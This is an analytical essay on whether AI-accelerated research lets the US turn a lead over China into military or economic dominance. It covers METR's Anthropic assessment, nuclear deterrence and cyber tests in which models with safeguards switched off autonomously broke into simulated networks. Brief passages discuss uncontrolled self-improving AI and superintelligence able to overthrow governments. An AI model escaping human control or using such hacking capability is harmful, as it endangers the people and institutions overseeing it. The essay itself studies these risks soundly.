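lag = t − (t − 7)/2 = (t + 7)/2

| Months since the leader sped up | Lag if the rival follows | Gap if the rival follows | Lag if it does not | Gap if it does not |
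|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 7 units | 7 months | 7 units |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| 14 | 7 | 14 | 10.5 | 21 |
| 24 | 7 | 14 | 15.5 | 31 |

For the first 7 months, nobody could use test results to tell the two cases apart. The lag takes time to change because the rival is still working through levels that the leader reached before speeding up.

The runaway claim usually assumes more than one doubling. If the leader's speed doubles every year and the rival follows exactly 7 months behind, the lag never changes, but the gap is about 12 units after one year, 23 after two and 46 after three. The gap equals the lag multiplied by the leader's average speed during the lag, so it can grow even while the lag shrinks. For example, a 4-month lag at double speed is a gap of 8 units, while a 7-month lag at the old speed is a gap of 7.

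The gap matters more in direct contests, such as when one country's AI attacks networks that the other's AI defends. The lag matters more where reaching a certain level is enough. For example, a country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons does not need to match every improvement in its rival's AI. The lag is also the time the leader has to use a new capability before the rival gets it, and any factories or weapons the leader needs must be built within that time. A decisive strategic advantage requires both a gap large enough for the leader to prevail and enough time to exploit it.

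### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

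The published calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The 1.4 figure is arguably better for comparing countries, because the American lead depends on the best American model at each date, whoever made it. With a 7-month lag, a speed of 1.4 gives a gap of about 10 units instead of 14.

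The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos. He thinks that explanation fails once the unreleased models are included.

Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, its gains depend partly on knowledge that a rival could use. METR took no payment but disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

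METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If speed rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this. But METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and it found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

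Progress has sped up before without such a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. The American lead on Epoch AI's index did not grow as a result and had shrunk sharply by January 2025. AI-assisted research may turn out differently because each improvement is supposed to help produce the next, but a single doubling of speed does not show that more speedups will follow.

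### Claude's 26 percent

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the type's AI involvement from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy).

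Work that Claude led is at level 4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level request and a person supervises. None of the work reached level 5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it. Anthropic relied on its own model to judge Claude's role. The jump from February may also overstate the change, because a small improvement can move many tasks across the threshold for level 4.

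The share of work that AI leads does not translate directly into a speed-up. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, output would rise by a factor of only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. To make researchers ten times as fast, AI would have to save nine tenths of their time. At Anthropic, for example, human review became a bottleneck in software development once Claude was writing most of the code.

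Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Half a year of growth is weak evidence for this forecast, particularly because the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

### The securities filing

American companies must file a description of their business and its risks before they sell shares to the public. In its filing, Anthropic wrote in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at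 METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current models. The filing carries more weight than an advertisement because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. But since the definition includes expected progress, meeting the threshold does not prove that progress has already doubled.

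The threshold also hid how close Anthropic was to it in the summer. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Publishing the estimate would have given readers much more information than saying it was below two.

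### How much of the speed-up depends on compute

To double overall progress, researchers have to work much more than twice as fast. Suppose half of past progress came from better methods and half from larger training runs. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra does a similar calculation that allows for good ideas becoming harder to find, and estimates that a roughly tenfold increase is needed, with a lot of uncertainty.

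Others get very different numbers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic thought that doubling progress would require about ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, which Greenblatt took to mean a gain of roughly 40-fold.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold. That would be more than enough by Greenblatt's estimate but far too little by Anthropic's. Such self-reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to estimate their own speed-up.

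METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the compute that researchers use for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have ten times as many ideas to test will want ten times as much compute to test them. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

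If AI multiplies labour and the company multiplies experiment compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase. Applying this to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to experiment compute. Tadepalli infers that Anthropic expanded its experiments this much, and acknowledges that the result depends on extra compute not becoming much more expensive. If it does, the company will buy less of it and AI will account for a larger share of the acceleration.

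For the lead over China, the division of credit matters less than how much a rival gains if it cannot buy the extra chips. Greenblatt's formula gives ten times the software progress when labour and experiment compute both increase tenfold, but only 3.5 times when labour alone does. A Chinese developer could therefore gain much less from equally good AI researchers.

This disadvantage would grow as AI replaced human researchers, because AI researchers need chips too. A rival with a fifth of the compute could run only a fifth as many AI researchers and a fifth as many experiments. China's many skilled researchers now partly make up for its shortage of chips, but they would matter much less if AI did all the research. The rival would still have the usual advantages of a follower.

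### The debate over an intelligence explosion

The runaway claim is most plausible if AI research can keep speeding up without more chips. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the pace of research, while the next generation takes 50 percent more research to build. If the first generation takes 12 months, the following ones take 9, 7 and 5 months, and progress accelerates until something stops it. But if experiment compute is fixed and Greenblatt's formula holds, doubling labour raises the pace of research by a factor of only 1.46. The next generation then takes 12.3 months and the one after that 12.6, so progress does not accelerate in this way. The 50 percent figure is only illustrative, but the example shows why researchers who agree that AI speeds up their work can disagree about whether progress will run away.

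In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion of this question on 27 November between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. Erdil described a "software-only singularity", in which better AI uses a fixed stock of compute and data so much more efficiently that it makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years because he finds the present evidence insufficient. Kokotajlo thinks it is more than 50 percent likely. He expects AI companies to automate the whole research process soon, and thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks today's weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, will then disappear quickly.

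METR's findings somewhat favour Kokotajlo. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The speed-up also surprised some forecasters, including Greenblatt, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But if Anthropic avoided a bottleneck by giving its researchers more compute, as Tadepalli argues, its experience is weak evidence about progress with a fixed stock of compute, and Erdil's doubt would still stand.

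Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the old speed. If that pace lasted, a rival 7 months behind would face a gap of almost 12 years of progress at the old rate. However, Erdil describes a process that eventually fizzles out. If the rival went through the same burst of progress 7 months later, it would close most of the gap unless the leader had used its advantage in the meantime. A constant lag can therefore produce an enormous but brief lead. Whether the leader could exploit it depends on how quickly AI models can be turned into military or economic power.

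Theft could end the lead even sooner. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal the superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. Stealing the model would nearly eliminate China's lag, however large it had been, although China would have fewer chips to run the model on.

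A government would struggle to know in advance which of these futures it faced. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new evidence may neither reveal an approaching intelligence explosion nor rule one out. That uncertainty would make it even harder for a rival to choose when to attack.

### Telling a growing lead from a constant one

The gap in scores also grows when both sides speed up, so only the lag can show whether the rival is falling further behind in time.

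| What to watch | Lag is growing | Lag is constant | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on the same private benchmarks over at least three model generations | Each Chinese generation arrives later than the last | It stays within a month or two | Comparing different tests, or different points in the release cycle |
| Chinese progress per year | It stays at the old rate | It speeds up some months after American progress does | Mistaking distillation for faster research |
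| Difference between the best internal and best public American models | It widens while Chinese developers release their best models promptly | It is stable on both sides | Treating slower releases as faster research |
| Time needed to match a new American capability | It lengthens for one capability after another | It stays the same | Leaving out capabilities that nobody has matched |

The most useful evidence for separating AI's contribution from that of compute would be a leading laboratory's rate of progress while its experiment compute was flat. If progress kept accelerating, the case for a software-only explosion would be much stronger, but if it slowed, the supply of chips would probably be limiting progress.

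So far, public results do not show a growing lag. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's lag shrank between July and October. If Chinese progress had stayed at its old rate while the American rate doubled in October 2025, a 7-month lag would have grown to 10.5 months by December 2026. Chinese developers may have sped up too, with help from AI or distillation, or much of the American acceleration may still be hidden in unreleased models. No comparable series of results from private benchmarks exists for the second half of 2026, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

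By October 2027 it should be easier to tell whether AI-assisted research is making the lead grow. If the pace of American progress had doubled and a rival had not sped up, the rival would then be 15.5 months behind. If American progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4, METR's lower figure, the rival would be about 12 months behind. In December 2026 the corresponding lags are 10.5 and 9 months, which are hard to distinguish from a lag of 7 months because methods of measuring it can differ by several months.

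Outsiders will also need to see the internal models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to let several independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. The evaluators would be most useful if they tested internal and public models on the same private tasks every few months and published the differences, even if the methods behind them stayed secret.

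## Whether the lead becomes military power

A lead in AI, even a growing one, endangers a rival only if the leader can use it to win wars or extract concessions. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security officials and experts. One of them, former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, said that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and that access to AI does little for a force that cannot.

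### From a better model to an advantage in the field

| Step | What has to happen | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The model does something useful that older ones could not, such as finding missile launchers in satellite images | Test results on that task, military contracts |
| Integration | Units change their software, training and orders to make use of it | New doctrine, new units, large exercises |
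| Testing | The force learns whether the system works against an opponent who is trying to defeat it | Live trials, delays, reported failures |
| Numbers | Factories build enough drones, missiles or sensors to matter | Budgets, deliveries, satellite images of factories |
| Adaptation | The advantage survives the enemy's countermeasures | Losses on both sides over months of fighting |

The lag between two countries' models can be very different from the lag between their armed forces:

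lead in the field = lag between models + rival's conversion time − leader's conversion time

Suppose the rival's models are 7 months behind and both armed forces need 24 months to turn a new model into a working capability. The leader then gets the capability 7 months before the rival. If the rival needs only 12 months, it gets the capability 5 months before the leader, despite having the worse model.

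A rival that produces faster can also cancel a head start. In a hypothetical case, a leader that builds 1,000 drones a month and starts seven months early has 7,000 when its rival begins. If the rival builds 3,000 a month, it catches up after three and a half months. A country with more factories might therefore worry less about being second.

AI could shorten the time it takes to turn a lead into military power by designing weapons, planning factories or writing training manuals. It could do less to speed up steps that depend on physical trials, construction or the approval of cautious officials. Software that runs on equipment a force already owns can be deployed sooner because it needs no new factories. A lead in models should therefore matter soonest in cyberattacks and intelligence analysis.

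### What recent wars suggest

The war in Ukraine shows that new technology can change what a weaker force can do. Ukraine had almost no navy, but its sea drones and missiles drove Russian warships out of the western Black Sea. Pruet and colleagues cite the war as a challenge to old assumptions about whether large weapons platforms can survive.

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly an enemy adapts. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how both sides invested in jamming and simple netting as drone use grew. Engineers then answered the jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and with software that steers a drone to its target after it loses its radio link. Weisiger argues that a force using AGI would constantly have to replace its equipment, because heavy firepower destroys anything that gives one side an edge. The rate of resupply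 would therefore limit what the AI could achieve.

Russia's cyberattacks have had a similarly limited effect. One disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as the invasion began in February 2022, but Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate and kept fighting. Weisiger points out that Russia had every incentive to use its full cyber arsenal but never disabled Ukrainian society.

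People controlled most of the drones in Ukraine, and neither side had a large lead in frontier models. The war is therefore weak evidence about what a very large lead in AI could do, though it is good evidence that capable opponents adapt. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was more lopsided, and Weisiger concludes from it that forces unprepared for modern battle should not fight a conventional war against an elite opponent. AI could widen the gap between such forces, so a lead might give a country power over weaker states even if it gave little over China or the United States.

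Winning battles may not produce the political result the winner wanted. The United States defeated the Iraqi army and the Taliban government quickly, but could not impose the political order it preferred in either country. Weisiger adds that better propaganda might backfire, because people who suspect an enemy's AI wrote a message may resist more stubbornly.

### Nuclear retaliation

A second-strike force is the nuclear weapons a state could still launch after an enemy had attacked it. States hide some of these weapons in submarines and protect others in concrete silos, and Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks. As long as enough of these weapons would survive an attack, a rival with much better AI would still risk its own cities by invading the state or trying to overthrow its government.

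Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that AI will probably not remove this protection (80000_Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, 2026). An attacker could try to destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive. They think a leader would need to be nearly certain of success before trying, because even 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could do enormous damage.

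Suppose a state has 300 missiles with one warhead each, and a surprise attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying each missile. On average, 15 warheads would survive. A strike with the same success rate would leave about 30 of China's roughly 600 warheads, or 85 of the roughly 1,700 long-range warheads that Russia keeps deployed. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 300 missiles is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all of them, the attacker would need a 99.965 percent chance of destroying each one.

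Missile defence helps the attacker a great deal. If s is the chance of destroying each missile on the ground, d the chance of intercepting each survivor and n the number of missiles, then

probability that none gets through = (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d))ⁿ

| Chance of destroying each missile (s) | Average survivors out of 300 | None gets through, without missile defence | None gets through, if defence stops 90% of survivors |
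|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 0.00002% | 22% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |

In a real attack, failures would be correlated. If the attacker's sensors worked as hoped, they might find nearly every launcher, but one unexpected countermeasure could hide dozens of them. A 10 percent chance of such a countermeasure would limit the attacker's chance of complete success to 90 percent, even if everything else worked perfectly. The attacker could not rule out this possibility beforehand, because it could not rehearse the attack on the real targets.

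Submarines make the result even more uneven. In the full 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of finding each of six submarines would miss at least one of them 26 percent of the time. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar to search for submarines. But the ocean is vast and noisy, seawater blocks most radar, and a navy can play recordings of its submarines to mislead the search.

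Cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon adds that a state facing an excellent missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. It would not need its own AGI to do this.

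### Whether fast progress could open a brief gap

Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not rule out a temporary window. They compare how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage with how quickly the threatened state adapts. If the leader learns to find mobile launchers in 6 months and its rival needs 18 months to change its patrols and build decoys, the rival is exposed for a year.

The United States had a similar advantage over Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The US Navy became much better at tracking them than most people realised. The advantage lasted for years, but the United States was never confident that it could destroy every Soviet nuclear weapon at once.

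AI might produce a larger gap. Pruet and colleagues imagine that it makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the science would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and the last of America's 12 new missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. Navies plan submarines to serve for decades and could not redesign them in time. But the leading country would still have to build the sensors and place them, some in waters that its rival controls.

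*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that a large lead could overcome these obstacles. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has been too expensive. If AI did most of the design, engineering and administrative work, it could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar satellites that monitor every ocean, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads, which could reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

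The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so building more missiles defeats the defence. The defence would win if the interceptor's price fell a hundredfold, to $100,000, but Pimpale predicts about a tenfold fall. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the attacker could add cheap decoys.

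Even a tenfold fall in costs is uncertain. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. The rest of the fall would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects savings there too, since much of the price of a specialised component covers its design and testing.

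Other strategists think a disarming strike need not be perfect to matter. They belong to the damage-limitation school, which has long influenced American policy, and they see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On this view, AI that greatly reduced the likely retaliation would make the leader's threats more credible, even if the leader never attacked. Most academics reply that no political goal is worth even a few destroyed cities, a disagreement that engineering tests can't settle.

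A gap is most dangerous if the rival cannot see it coming. AI that finds launchers in data the leader already collects could arrive quickly and without any visible sign, while thousands of missile interceptors in orbit would be obvious for years before they were ready. By the calculation above, though, an attacker would probably need both excellent tracking and a strong missile defence, and building the defence would give the rival time to respond. A sudden disarming strike is therefore unlikely even if AI progress is very fast.

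The rival's response could itself be dangerous. The rival might build more warheads, prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack, or authorize junior officers to fire. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that governments act on what they believe about a technology, so a rival might take these steps against a capability the leader does not have.

### Cyber power

In 2026, AI improved faster at cyberattacks than at almost anything else of obvious military use. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human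 help. This network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

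These results are strong evidence that the application exists, but much weaker evidence about access to defended military systems. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards, as they had for the American models in July. A real attacker would know far less about a secret military network and would have to avoid alerting its defenders.

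Tests on real products show the limits more clearly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class. But because the other scores rose so much in one generation, that result from December 2026 is weak evidence that models will still fail the most difficult challenges in 2028.

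A disarming cyberattack would also have to succeed against many systems at once. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. At that rate, an attacker who needed to enter ten separate networks would get into all ten only 8 percent of the time. Many critical military systems are also not connected to the internet. Attackers have reached such systems before, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Weisiger doubts that even AGI could do it reliably.

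Staying inside a network is harder than entering it once. Each month gives the defenders another chance to notice the intruder, replace the equipment or patch the flaw. Suppose defenders find and fix 10 percent of an attacker's secret flaws every month. After a year, 28 percent of the flaws still work. If an attack needs three particular flaws in sequence, the chance that all three still work is about 2 percent. The attacker can find new flaws, but the advantage lasts only while he finds them faster than the defenders fix them.

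AI speeds up both cyberattack and cyberdefense. A defender can run a model on its own source code, which an attacker may not have, and repair the flaws it finds. But armed forces can be slow to update the software in old weapons, so a new model may help the attacker first. A new cyber capability could therefore open a real window of vulnerability, which would close as defenders caught up on repairs.

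The ability to attack also spreads quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that a second American developer had reached Mythos Preview's level within weeks. In July, Kimi K3 completed what appears to be the same simulated attack once in ten attempts. Nobody has yet shown a Chinese model matching the December result. If one does by mid-2027, the advantage will have lasted about as long as earlier ones. Rivals that gain the capability can also use it for defence.

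Secret access to a rival's systems also makes the balance of power harder to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. Both governments could then expect to win. The attacker could not correct the victim's mistake by revealing its access, because the victim would immediately close it off.

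### How large a lead would have to be

According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a leader in AI has a decisive strategic advantage only if it reduces the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it can accept. Patell and Guest consider it unclear whether any lead in AI could achieve this against a nuclear power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the idea that the advantage arrives at a particular level of AI. They suggest that a state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. On this view, the advantage depends on the gap between the two states, and no single breakthrough need be decisive. If the required gap were 15 levels, a leader 7 months ahead would have to advance by more than two levels a month. The levels are hypothetical, but the example shows why a short lead can be decisive only if progress is extremely fast.

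They give several reasons why such a distance would be hard to reach. Military strength depends partly on having large numbers of important weapons, and robotics has advanced too slowly to make a sudden jump in production likely. Diminishing returns and theft would also help a follower catch up. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means resisting the most capable governments.

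A short lead could still matter in an intelligence explosion, because AI that rapidly improved itself could advance many levels before the rival caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would increase the risk of people losing control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. That risk is a good reason for the leader not to race, but it doesn't make the rival safer, because a superintelligence that nobody controls would threaten the rival too.

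Weisiger doubts that even perfect intelligence would bring easy victories. A defender who guards one of three routes, chosen at random, will stop the best possible planner a third of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was brilliant but also a gamble. The attacking army could have been surrounded if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. AGI might pick the best gamble available without being able to remove the risk. It might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

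Pruet and colleagues describe how better planning could still produce a sudden advantage. Some moves look attractive until the planner looks far enough ahead. In chess, for example, capturing a sacrificed piece can lead to checkmate eight moves later. A state whose AI could plan eight moves ahead could set such traps for a state whose AI could plan only six, and a modest improvement might be enough to gain that ability. This is plausible for logistics and campaign planning. But commanders in war have incomplete information and chance events accumulate, so looking further ahead may help less than it does in chess.

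People who expect AI to produce entirely new weapons object more broadly that a list of today's obstacles might not account for those weapons. Few strategists in early 1938 could have named the weapon that would matter most. Scientists discovered nuclear fission that December, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb less than seven years later.

This is a fair reason not to rule out a decisive advantage. But Fearon points out that if a debater can assume AGI has any power physics allows, no defence can ever count as an answer. A claim about a new weapon needs dates, quantities and an explanation of how the weapon would prevent nuclear retaliation, because a weapon that won every conventional battle would still leave the leader's cities exposed.

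### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it had by far the largest economy in the world. Yet the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe during those years, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States responded to the blockade by flying in supplies.

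Restraint may explain why the United States did not launch a nuclear attack while it had a monopoly on the bomb. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they wanted neither another war nor the reputation of an aggressor. Another possible explanation is that the monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. The military stored them in pieces, a team of about 40 people needed two days to assemble one, and only around 30 bombers could carry them.

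In May 1949, an American military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the attack to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States had completed the application step in 1945, but it still had too few bombs four years later.

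The monopoly also ended sooner than the United States expected. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design its spies had obtained from the American programme. Three weeks later, the CIA, whose analysts had not yet learned of the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. A government that had planned to use its lead in the early 1950s would have found it already gone.

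The case is strong evidence that a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon does not automatically bring dominance. It cannot show how much of the failure to dominate was due to restraint and how much to weakness, because both worked against dominance. A country with a lead in AI might build up its forces faster, or find a way to disarm a rival without killing millions. Its leaders might also be less restrained.

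A rival would be unwise to rely on restraint that the leader could abandon. Patell and Guest therefore look for ways the United States could make its restraint credible, such as public promises that would damage its reputation if it broke them. They acknowledge that a government's aims may change as its power grows, and that it might value what it could gain more than its reputation. But a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until then. A rival also has less reason to risk a war if it doubts that the leader could gain a decisive advantage or would use it to destroy other states.

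### Evidence of conversion

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether evidence about an AI risk will arrive in time for them to change course. The clearest signs that an AI lead has become military power are often secret or appear only in war. Large exercises, equipment deliveries and construction in orbit are less conclusive, but outsiders can see them earlier.

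| Area | Would show conversion | Would only seem to |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | A navy tracks all of a rival's missile submarines at once for months, despite decoys | It detects one submarine, or a new sensor works in a calm-water trial |
| Missile defence | Thousands of deployed interceptors stop large test salvos that include decoys | An interceptor hits one missile on a known path |
| Cyber power | An attacker keeps access to defended military networks for months, despite patches, and disrupts their operations | A model defeats a simulated network |
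| Conventional forces | Ordinary units beat a skilled opponent who is free to improvise, and factories deliver the system in large numbers | A company wins a contract or gives a demonstration |
| War | One side keeps losing far less than before, months after the enemy has begun to adapt | A new weapon succeeds in its first weeks |
| Nuclear balance | Independent experts who know both forces conclude that few of the rival's weapons would survive | The rival builds more warheads, which may show only that it is afraid |
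| Political power | A nuclear-armed rival gives up something it had treated as vital, and the AI-based threat is the best explanation | A weaker state gives way, or the rival concedes something it cared little about |

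## Whether the lead becomes economic power

A lead in AI could also shift power between two countries without any new weapon, by making one economy much larger than the other. Companies with better models might produce more with the same staff. AI developers could spend their profits on more chips and so extend the lead. Foreign companies might come to depend on one country's AI, and its government could then threaten to cut them off.

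Having the best model does not automatically give a country more economic power. American developers sell their models in most of the world, so a company in Germany can use a new one on the day it comes out. The productivity gain from better models gives the United States an advantage mainly over China, where those developers do not offer their models and companies use Chinese ones that are some months behind.

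Reinvestment is hard to observe from outside. The five largest cloud companies were on track to spend more than $650 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*. But they can fund this spending by borrowing or with money from older businesses such as advertising and retail, so it is good evidence of what they expect from AI but much weaker evidence of what they have earned from it.

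### Inventing a technology or putting it to use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can raise productivity in almost every industry but take decades to do so. He thinks the country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology furthest through its economy, even if another country invented it or had the best version first.

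One of Ding's examples is the United States before 1914. Germany led the world in chemicals, and European scientists were ahead in much basic research. But American companies spread machine tools and standardised parts through one industry after another, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But the United States then gained more from computers because it used them across the whole economy. Ding also believes China is much worse at spreading technology than most people assume, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*.

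There have been only a few industrial revolutions to compare, and the United States also had a growing population and a huge domestic market. Ding's cases are therefore moderate evidence for a general rule, but better evidence that the gains come late. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The big savings came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

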